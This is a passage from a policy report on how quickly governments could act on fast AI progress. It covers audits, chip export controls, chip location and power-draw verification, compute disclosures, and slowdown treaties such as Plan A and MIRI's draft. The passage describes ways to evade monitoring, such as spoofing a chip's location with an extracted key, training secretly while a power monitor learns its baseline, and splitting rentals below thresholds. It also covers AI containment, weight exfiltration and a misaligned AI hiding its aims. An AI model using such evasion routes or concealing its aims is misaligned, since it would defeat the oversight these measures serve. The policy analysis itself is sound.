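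Accountants' experience is another reason to start early. The oversight board's first standard for auditing internal controls was too expensive, and the board replaced it after only three years. By then, though, thousands of companies had documented their controls and auditors had learnt which checks were worth making. AI auditors will likewise need practice at handling secrets, reading logs and dealing with uncooperative managers, which they can get from procedural audits.

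People may mistake a clean procedural audit for proof of safety. Lehman Brothers received a favourable opinion on its internal controls for its 2007 financial year and failed in September 2008. The auditor had assessed the bank's accounting controls, which were not meant to show whether it had borrowed too much. A politician who hears that an AI company has "passed its safety audit" may make the same mistake, and the company will have an incentive to encourage it. Legislators could reduce the risk by requiring auditors to state on the first page of their reports which questions they did not examine. They could also specify that a favourable audit does not protect a company against legal claims.

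A takeoff would leave few chances to learn from mistakes. If a five-year takeoff began in January 2027, Illinois could have four rounds of annual audits before the takeoff ended, and each report might describe models that the company had already replaced. The Act's quarterly summaries of risks from models used internally could be more timely, but the companies write those themselves. Substantive audits would come later still. If AI researchers took five years from Cotra's essay of September 2026 to agree on criteria, as accountants did between 1987 and 1992, they would finish in autumn 2031, a few months before the takeoff ended. Capable AI might speed this up, but people would then be relying on the systems under audit to help design the audit.

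## Export controls and other controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the United States published a rule that stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips without a licence, and the chip limits took effect two weeks later. This was the fastest binding response among the cases covered here, because officials already had the legal power and did not need another government's consent. Governments could also use chips to check what AI developers are doing, but some of the equipment for that does not exist yet.

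| Rule | Trigger | Decision | Entry into force | Operation | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chip rule | July 2022: officials announce a review | 7 October 2022 | 7 to 21 October 2022 | 21 October 2022: AI chip sales need a licence | 3 months |
| 2023 revision | November 2022: Nvidia offers China a slightly altered chip | October 2023 | November 2023 | November 2023 | 1 year |
| AI diffusion rule: worldwide licences | No single event | January 2025 | January 2025 | Never: dropped in May 2025 | None |
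| H200 chips for China | December 2025: president's announcement | January 2026 | January 2026 | January 2026: officials review each application | 5 weeks |
| Remote-access rule | October 2023: officials ask for comments on cloud access | November 2026 | November 2026 | November 2026; February 2027 for existing services | Just over 3 years |

### How the first rule took effect so quickly

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, told Congress in July 2022 that it was reviewing its controls on China. In late August, the chip designers Nvidia and AMD received notices that certain sales to China would need a licence, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*. The bureau issued the general rule on 7 October. Limits on chipmaking equipment took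 effect immediately, limits on Americans' work for advanced Chinese chip factories on 12 October, and limits on AI chips and supercomputers on 21 October, according to the bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).

Companies now needed a licence to sell China chips above a set level of performance, and the bureau would normally refuse it. The rule also covered chips that foreign factories made with American technology. Without that provision, the rule would have missed most of Nvidia's chips, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them.

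Congress had made this speed possible with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts export rules from the usual requirements to publish a draft, take comments and wait before the final rule takes effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) invited comments until 12 December, seven weeks after the chip limits took effect. The bureau also had a working licensing system, and expected the rule to add only about 1,700 applications a year. It had to persuade a few large companies to stop certain sales, which is much easier than finding out what a foreign laboratory is doing.

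The three-month lead time still somewhat understates how long the government took to act, because it counts only from when officials announced their review. People outside government had already been expecting action for a while by then. The law firm Wilson Sonsini called the rule "long-awaited".

### Quick to change and quick to undo

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia then sold China versions of its chips with slower data exchange, the A800 and later the H800. The bureau closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the data-exchange test. The new licence requirement took effect on 17 November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), and it also applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries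 in other countries. In December 2024 the bureau added limits on high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI chips with data.

In January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office, the bureau issued the AI diffusion rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for trusted buyers, and put new controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* explains that the rule took effect immediately but gave companies until 15 May to meet most of its requirements. In May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026, so exporters were unsure for 18 months which parts still applied.

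Other rules were equally short-lived. In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the 2023 limits, but in July it agreed to allow the sales again. On 30 September the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its trade blacklist to companies owned by firms already on the list. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended that rule from 10 November, less than six weeks later, under a trade truce with China.

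The Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its limits on chip sales to China on 15 January 2026, in a rule that took effect the day it was published. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau considers each application to sell China Nvidia's H200 or a similar chip on its merits. It had previously presumed that it would refuse these applications. Sales of a chip to China may not exceed half its sales in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

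One agency can issue or withdraw such a rule without a vote. Congress could make the controls harder to undo by writing them into law, but they would take longer to adopt and to update when Nvidia designed a new chip. A five-year takeoff would include at least one American presidential election, so a developer or foreign government that disliked a control could wait for the next president.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

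Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy restricted chips could often rent them in another country. The bureau's latest rule is meant to close this gap. Under its main provision, which took effect on 19 November, a seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

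The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on how many calculations a chip can do and how precise they are. About 760 H200 chips reach it. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule just by spreading chips over several buildings. A data centre that already serves Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

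The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies' own data centres there can qualify for an exemption. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) notes that the department again used its 2018 powers to skip prior notice and comment.

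Skipping those steps saved months at the end of a process that had taken years. Officials had asked for comments on cloud access in October 2023, and the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* calls this rule "long-awaited" as well. A government may therefore need three years to decide on a chip rule, even if it can then apply the rule in three days.

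### What the controls have achieved

Nobody knows how many restricted chips have reached China, and estimates depend on indirect evidence. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimate that between about ten thousand and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the total so far at more than 1.5 gigawatts of Nvidia chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is about a million chips. CyberScoop mentions reports that Nvidia made $12 billion of deals with the Chinese company Megaspeed and that some of the chips involved may have gone to China.

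Chinese developers' best public models have stayed within months of the best American ones. Critics conclude that the controls have cost American companies sales and given Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei a protected market, without slowing Chinese AI much. Supporters reply that the gap would be smaller without the controls, and that the controls had many loopholes. Chinese companies could buy the H800 until late 2023 and rent better chips abroad for three years after that.

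Critics and supporters of export controls both cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained its 2024 model V3 on about 2,000 H800 chips. Critics say V3 proves that good engineers can manage with restricted hardware. Supporters point out that the rules at the time allowed the H800, and that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called the chip ban a bigger problem than money.

The gap between American and Chinese models doesn't show whether export controls work, because chips are only one cause of the gap. Chinese developers can read published research and train their models on the outputs of American models, which narrows the gap whatever chips they have. A chip shortage may do more to limit how many people can use a model and how many experiments its developer can run. These limits would matter more during a takeoff, when a developer would also need chips to run its automated researchers.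 A gap of a few months would also mean a larger difference in ability if AI were improving faster.

The remote-access rule may provide better evidence. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, and expects Chinese laboratories to train more of their models at home and run them abroad. If the rule holds, Chinese developers will have lost their main legal way around the limits. If they then fall further behind over the next year or two, that would support the controls' defenders.

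### Which controls could start soonest

Export controls limit who can get chips. To limit what people do with the chips, governments would need to know where they are and what they are running. The most useful guide to how long this would take is *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. Scher and Thiergart assumed that governments strongly wanted an agreement but that a well-resourced state might try to cheat. They judged verification feasible even if governments needed it very soon, but it would then require access to data centres, because the vast majority of the technical methods need years of research first.

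| Control | What people must design, make or install | Published estimate or precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on data centres and training runs | Thresholds and a way to count compute | 90 days under a US order of 2023 |
| Checks on cloud customers | Ownership checks and records of use | 90 days for existing services under the 2026 rule |
| Inspection of data centres | Access rights, trained inspectors, cameras | Possible at once if governments agree, according to Scher and Thiergart |
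| Location checks on chips | Secure chips and a network of servers | No firm estimate |
| Add-on verification device | A secure processor in a tamper-proof case, fitted to each chip | Under two years to design and test one version, then installation |
| New chips with built-in verification | A new chip design, then years of sales | Years of research, then stock turnover |

#### Reports and checks on customers

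Reporting requirements need no new hardware. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government within 90 days about training runs above 10^26 operations and about very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations advisory brief, states that outsiders can verify the amount of compute and how its owners allocate it, either now or in the near future.

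Developers need a common method of counting compute. Suppose a company spends 8 × 10^25 operations on training a model and another 3 × 10^25 on generating the text it trains on. The model is below a threshold of 10^26 operations if only the first figure counts, and above it if both do. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute that went into the final system. It also points out that two models can differ by only a little extra training, and suggests that regulators might set rules for developers or families of models instead of for each model.

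To check its customers, a cloud company has to find out who ultimately owns them and add up how much computing they use. The 2026 rule gives data centres 90 days for this, though they already had staff doing similar checks. A determined customer could hide behind a front company, or rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold at every one.

#### Location checks

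A chip can show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers whose positions are known. If a server in Singapore sends a signal and gets a reply within five milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that no other machine can answer for it.

The weak point of location checks is the chip's key, because someone who extracts it can take the chip to Shanghai and leave a computer in Singapore to send the replies. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect location checks to need better protection against tampering, either in new chips or in a second processor beside each existing one. Cheaper versions that run as ordinary software could come sooner and might catch a careless smuggler, but they would be little use against a government.

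#### Inspections

Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately, and they would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory. Export controls help by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments must take part. This benefit would be temporary if the controls led China to build a complete chip industry of its own, because foreign inspectors would then need access to Chinese factories too.

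"Immediately" refers only to the technology. Governments could spend years agreeing on what inspectors may do, as they did at the IAEA. The inspectors would also need training, and someone would have to set a minimum size for the data centres they inspect. Scher and Thiergart think a group of 5,000 chips might matter if it were used together with several others, because developers are learning to train one model across many sites.

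#### Finding out what a chip is doing

Counting chips does not show whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. An operator could keep a record of every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the jobs in a separate data centre. If the results matched the record and the recorded jobs accounted for nearly all of the chips' computing time, too little time would remain for a forbidden training run. The hard part is building the inspectors' data centre, because both governments would have to trust it with their secrets.

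Governments could also limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside. Text for customers would fit through the slow links, but the much larger amount of data that chips exchange during training would not. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would be enough, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code.

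A third method is to measure electricity. Scher and Thiergart expected it to be difficult to identify a chip's work from power use alone if the operator was trying to hide it, but a recent experiment is more encouraging. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, placed a sensor around the supply cable of an AI chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, answering queries or training. A program then learnt the patterns of current for idling and answering queries, without any examples of training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the intervals in which the chip was training, even when Kimpson used five tricks to disguise it. When the chip switched back and forth between permitted work and training, the program caught all 188 attempts, usually within about three seconds.

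The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At this rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine readings or ignore brief alarms. Kimpson also found a more serious weakness. If the operator secretly trains a model while the program is learning what permitted work looks like, the program treats training as normal and may never raise an alarm. Inspectors would need to supervise those first recordings themselves.

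#### Verification inside the chip

The most ambitious controls build inspection into the hardware. In one proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, a secure processor sits beside the AI chip. It can save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the work the operator has declared, and block connections to other chips. If someone opens its case, the case destroys the chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

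The figure of "less than two years" excludes the time needed to make millions of devices and install them in working data centres. Ansari (2026), who assesses 20 hardware controls in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cautions that policy proposals often rely on controls that engineers have hardly examined. Governments can still act before a complete system is ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, argues that strict control of even one part of the AI supply chain can be useful.

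### How long new chips take to replace old ones

If engineers cannot add a control to existing chips, it spreads only as companies buy new ones. How fast it spreads depends on how fast the total stock of compute grows. If the stock doubles every year, chips sold from today make up half of it after one year, three-quarters after two and seven-eighths after three. The table ignores the retirement of old chips, which would raise the new chips' share.

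| Years after secure chips go on sale | Share of stock if it doubles every year | Share of stock if it doubles every three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 21% |
| 2 | 75% | 37% |
| 3 | 88% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 69% |

Developing a secure chip adds to the delay. Suppose work on one starts in January 2027 and takes three years, and every advanced chip sold from January 2030 includes the secure design. If the stock of chips doubles every year, secure chips make up half of it in January 2031 and three-quarters in January 2032, when a five-year takeoff that began in 2027 would end. If the stock doubles every three years, they make up only 37% by January 2032.

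Controls built into new chips spread sooner when the stock of AI chips grows quickly. If the stock doubles every year, chips without the controls are only an eighth of it after three years. But those older chips still have as much computing power as all the world's AI chips had when secure chips first went on sale, and a government could hide enough of them to run a serious AI programme. Slower chip production would delay the spread of secure chips. If an agreement stopped production, their share would stop rising, and inspectors would depend on add-on devices and visits during the halt.

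### Audited reports on how companies use their compute

The AI Futures Project has proposed a control that could begin before any of this hardware exists. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) calls on AI companies to report regularly how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published a week later, sets out the steps in detail.

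The company logs every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip, the time and the data or model involved. Staff and AI systems then sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the totals every two weeks, along with the likely error and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company says do not improve capabilities. In their hypothetical example, a company uses 64% of its compute to improve capabilities and 19% to serve customers. To slow down, it could cut the share for capabilities to about 20% and sell most of the freed compute to customers, so it would still earn money from its chips.

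Lifland's main argument is that almost every other way of slowing AI depends on such reports. A company might promise not to use a new model internally for three months, or not to train large models without approval. It could break either promise by using chips the auditors don't know about, so the auditors have to account for all of its compute. They also have to check that it has not labelled capability research as something else.

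Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not hold up if a company were under pressure to cheat. With extra measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company with a 15% cap on capability research might be using 21%. The boundary between safety and capability research is also vague, because research that makes a model more reliable can make it both safer and more capable.

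The companies could start much sooner than a treaty could take effect, because they already own the chips and keep records of many of the jobs. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They published quickly, only six weeks before that January, and had little confidence in any one detail. A later start would shorten the delay. They also expect that lawmakers could write a mandatory version faster once companies had built and tested a voluntary one. They suggest that companies begin by adding the reports to the safety frameworks that California already requires.

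### If better algorithms need fewer chips

The most common objection to controls on compute is that they lose their effect as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart list this as one of the core difficulties of verification.

Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train in 2027, and better algorithms cut the number to a third each year. In 2029 it takes about 11,000 chips, and in 2032 about 400. By 2037 two chips are enough, and no inspector could find them. The real decline would probably be less smooth, since some algorithms help much less at small scale. It could also be faster if AI did the research. Either way, compute controls could work for much of a five-year takeoff and fail before the end of a ten-year one.

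Lowering the limit each year works only until it reaches the size of an ordinary company's data centre, because regulators would then have too many sites to inspect and too many harmless users to license.

Lifland proposes slowing algorithmic progress too, by capping the compute used for research. Developers need compute to test new ideas, so a cap would slow the progress that weakens the other limits. It would also avoid what Lifland calls a "software overhang". If an agreement delays only large training runs, researchers keep finding better algorithms, and capabilities could jump as soon as the next run gets approval. Someone could also steal the unused algorithms and train a model elsewhere.

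A cap on research compute only partly answers the objection. It cannot undo the discovery of existing algorithms, and some useful ideas need very few chips to test. It also does not bind a developer in a country that has not accepted it, although export controls could limit how many chips that developer has. If AI systems become much better at choosing experiments, they may find more improvements with the compute the cap still allows. Governments would then have to tighten the cap just as the automated researchers became most valuable to their owners.

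## Proposals for a verified slowdown of AI

Chip controls could also enforce an agreement to slow AI down, and two groups of researchers have proposed detailed terms for one. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out "Plan A", a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 would stop AI development before a takeoff began. No government has adopted either proposal. Diplomats and companies launched several looser initiatives in late 2026, but none requires anyone to slow down.

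| Proposal | Trigger | Decision | Entry into force | Operation | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, in its own scenario | Late 2020s: alarming advances in AI | 2029 | By 2030 | 2030: monitoring in place | About 1 to 3 years |
| MIRI's draft treaty | None yet | None yet | None | None | None |
| Singapore's UN framework convention | No single event | None yet: proposed September 2026 | None | None | None |
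| Paris Call | No single event | November 2026 | Voluntary | No deadlines | None |
| OpenAI's common limits | No single event | None yet: proposed November 2026 | None | None | None |

### Plan A: a long takeoff by agreement

Plan A presents its recommendation as a story. It assumes that the American government makes wise choices throughout, but it tries to predict how other countries would really behave, including when they would cheat for their own benefit. In the story, AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the winner makes a deal with China in 2029.

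The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips and track down the existing ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the project's estimate that they could find 98.5% of them, since most are in data centres too big to hide. The chips then go to licensed sites where each country's auditors can see what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to prepare. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo about the plan, put the initial cost of the hardware at less than $10 billion. The hardware would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

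At first, developers everywhere stop training new models. They resume in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capabilities, which both governments raise at the same time. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek still build and sell the models. In the mid-2030s AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and the governments stop raising the ceiling.

For the next few years, vast numbers of these expert-level systems work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims people intend. Researchers don't have to trust the systems fully, because the data centres are built to contain them. The network connections are so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and guards search visitors for USB drives. Around 2040, once researchers are sure that the AI is aligned, governments give it the final say over decisions such as whether to launch nuclear weapons. Superintelligence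 follows soon after. If alignment is still unsolved by then, the pause can continue.

The takeoff in this story lasts about ten years if counted from 2030, when AI is on the brink of automating its own research, or about five if counted from expert-level AI. Either way, it fits the five-to-ten-year range considered here, and governments create it on purpose.

The story's dates already look late. In November, the project's forecasters said they expected AI to take over research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed it down. If superintelligence followed within a year, it would arrive before the president who makes the deal took office.

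#### Open research, closed weights

Plan A requires companies to publish how they train their models. Kokotajlo argues that outsiders could then check whether a company was cutting corners and what values it was training into its AI. Safety researchers could also build on each other's work. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the appeal in its subtitle, "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Companies would have less reason to look for discoveries they had to share, which would help slow algorithmic progress, as the AI Futures Project wants.

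The weights themselves stay secret, for two reasons that *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* quotes from the scenario. A hidden project could use downloaded weights to start an intelligence explosion, and anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. In the default forecast, superintelligence arrives only two months after AI that outperforms the top experts, so a hidden project that obtained such a model would need little further work to reach superintelligence.

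Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan were more worried about the published algorithms. One argued that open research would probably lead to a method so efficient that it could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware that inspectors wouldn't check, and wanted to restrict what researchers may tell each other. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, though he was open to them if governments were willing to impose them.

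Another reader used a hypothetical example to show how hard it would be to police algorithms. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use, and academics notice that the model also seems smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are busy with complaints about model bias and environmental harm. By the time they have talked to their Indian counterparts, European and American companies have copied the method. The reader doubted that such regulation could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold, and preferred to control chips and factories because they are physical objects. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, has since conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, because openness would not be enough.

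### MIRI's draft: stopping before the takeoff

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty, which is meant to stop AI from advancing before it can automate AI research. The treaty would therefore postpone the start of a takeoff, potentially by decades, but would not lengthen one that had already begun.

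The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The threshold for the ban is a hundredth of the threshold in the new American state laws. It is also below the roughly 4 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, so nobody could legally train that model again. People could keep using existing AI.

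Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A group that stayed within the chip limit and trained at a typical speed would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. Intelligence agencies and police would look for hidden chips using sales records, electricity use and informants. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to declared chips, at least until engineers had developed tamper-resistant controls built into them.

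Better algorithms would weaken a fixed limit, so the draft also restricts research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would enforce this partly through interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers. This is probably the weakest part of the draft, because a researcher can work out an idea on paper and tell nobody.

| | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
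|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | About 2040 | Not until it is safe, potentially decades away |
| Training | A temporary halt, then a rising ceiling | Ban above 10^24 operations |
| Chips | Numbers keep growing, at audited sites | Large groups of chips only at monitored sites |
| Research on algorithms | Companies publish it | Governments restrict it |
| Enforcement | Each side can destroy the other's new data centres | Sanctions, and disruption of forbidden projects if necessary |

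Scher and colleagues also describe stages by which governments could build up from today's rules to the full draft treaty. They believe the full treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but accept that the political will does not exist. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did, so other countries would have to join too.

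### Slow down or stop?

The choice between slowing AI down and stopping it depends mainly on how long an agreement would last. The AI Futures Project expects a complete halt to collapse within about a decade. The American-Russian START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted about thirty years, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two. If governments only waited during a halt, the race would resume where it had stopped, possibly in a worse political climate. The project therefore wants to use the time to build AI that can help with alignment.

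The risk of cheating is another reason not to pause for too long. In the scenario, a secret Chinese project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. With so few chips, it is estimated to need more than ten years to reach superintelligence. A thirty-year pause would give it enough time unless somebody discovered it.

MIRI's Nate Soares thinks Plan A is the best concrete vision of a good future so far, but doubts that it would work. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Soares expects people who work on alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers and continue anyway. He still sees some hope in the attempt because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop. The AI Futures Project is unsure whether it prefers Plan A, and told readers that a full stop might be better.

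One reader suggested making a stop last by dismantling the chip industry, including the machines that print the most advanced chips. The reader estimated that rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would then take 10 to 20 years. Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as Plan A or better. But a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter much more in a world where nobody else had any.

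### What happens if the deal breaks down

Plan A limits algorithms much more strictly than chips, so the world's computing power keeps growing during the slowdown. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson considers how this growth would matter if the agreement failed. The AI Futures Project's figures imply that compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The table applies those figures to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

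| Year the deal fails | Compute compared with 2030 | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Same | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | Less than a day |

The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to address this problem. China would build its new data centres in Canada, where American forces could quickly seize them, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, within China's reach. Each side's chips would also need regular coded messages from the other side to keep working. If one country cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's new data centres, and both would return to roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

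Davidson doubts that anyone could detect cheating and respond within days. Even a country that could do so might hesitate to destroy the cheat's data centres because, as in nuclear deterrence, it would expect to lose its own in retaliation. It would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could replace them, which by then might make up most of the economy. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems decide whether to respond. This would entrust AI with military force during a slowdown meant to avoid trusting it too early.

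Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that exposed data centres could make a crisis more dangerous. A government with nuclear submarines that can survive a first strike can wait to find out whether an alarm is false, but one with defenceless data centres would be tempted to act at once. Friedman also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with their own governments.

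Davidson would rather stop building data centres and chip factories, and let software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if they needed them, but would find it very hard to destroy chips they had come to depend on. The drawbacks are that new algorithms may make an AI's reasoning unreadable, whereas extra chips need not, and that algorithms can leak to hidden projects. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* encourages others to write a version of the plan that limits compute instead, and says it would be easier to enforce.

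How much the extra chips matter depends on which takeoff model is right. If AI would improve itself explosively on the chips that already exist, more chips would only speed up a disaster. But in some of the AI Futures Project's own simulations, a shortage of chips prevents an explosion, and in that case the extra chips under Plan A could create the danger the plan is meant to avoid.

### How an agreement would end

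MIRI's proposal would lift its limits once experts broadly agreed that methods for aligning superintelligence worked, and Plan A has a similar test. None of the treaties that Finke reviewed set conditions under which it would end entirely, so they offer no precedent for either test.

A fixed end date would be the simplest rule. But if companies were confident that governments would not renew the limits, they could spend the waiting period preparing to race. Finke would therefore pair the date with a new organisation that sets conditions for further development.

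Finke bases the four-month notice period for withdrawal on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and starts building a site for them. Members would want to be free of the limits by the time the site was ready. Four months is shorter than about 70% of the notice periods in a sample of 86 diplomatic agreements.

The same four months' notice would help little under Plan A, where every major power already has enormous data centres. By Davidson's figures, a country that gave notice in 2033 and broke the rules the same day could have superintelligence two weeks later. The notice period would protect the other members only if they could check that the departing country was still obeying the limits.

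### Would the United States and China agree?

China has a good reason to accept Plan A, since it is behind and the deal would bring it close to a tie. In the plan's figures, which Davidson cites, the United States' share of the world's compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. China also gets access to all the published algorithms. These terms make the deal hard to sell in Washington. Davidson also worries that if the agreement failed, China would be in a much better position to win the race that followed. Some of the critics Mowshowitz quotes think no bargain is possible, because China would accept only equality and the United States would insist on staying ahead.

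China's leaders may also want something other than what would benefit their country. One reader pointed out that Plan A would make ordinary Chinese people far richer but reduce the power of the officials who would have to approve it. Another replied that those officials could lose everything if the United States built superintelligence first. This argument is strong only if the officials believe superintelligence is near, and the second reader thought neither government believed that yet.

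Plan A expects strong opposition in the United States from the leading AI companies, which would have to give up their secrets. It puts the chance that something like it happens at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the plan were carried out, but he prefers it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

Kokotajlo compares the deal to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two countries had been hostile before the war and spied on each other during it, but their staffs were constantly in touch. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials running the slowdown together in the same way. The comparison gives reason to hope that rivals can start cooperating quickly, but the wartime allies had a common enemy who had already attacked them.

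By late July, a few weeks after publishing the plan, Kokotajlo had come to prefer a different first step, in which the United States regulates its own companies and then invites China to match it. American officials wouldn't have to wait for a treaty, and he expects Chinese companies to slow down too because they depend heavily on American advances. Scher and colleagues' estimate of six months suggests this effect would be brief, but even a six-month lead might leave time to negotiate if the groundwork had already been done.

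### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would deprive the world of useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets through inspections, and end the United States' lead. Plan A projects much smaller losses, because AI would keep improving until the mid-2030s. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

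In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036 only 8% of Americans have jobs. The rest live on a "citizen's dividend", which starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. Mowshowitz finds the growth forecasts too optimistic but thinks the plan would still work if growth were much slower. The forecasts still matter politically, because a government would find it harder to defend a slowdown that did not make people rich.

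The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok, whom Mowshowitz quotes, doubts that a pause would teach researchers much. He argues that AI has become safer as it has become more capable, and that nobody who stopped work in 2023 could have learnt how to make Claude Mythos safe. This is a better argument against stopping now than against Plan A, which lets AI reach expert level before the long pause. Even so, lessons from weaker systems might not apply to superintelligence. Kokotajlo worries that a clever, misaligned AI could hide its aims until it was too late to correct them, so ordinary trial and error would not reveal the problem.

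Others fear the slowdown itself, including the technologist Ramez Naam, who calls Plan A "a recipe for authoritarianism" and says it violates the spirit of the American constitution's protections of speech and privacy. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the rules would resemble those in other industries. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, much as food producers do. But the plan also lets either the United States or China halt the chips in the other's data centres, whereas food inspection doesn't give foreign governments the power to shut down farms.

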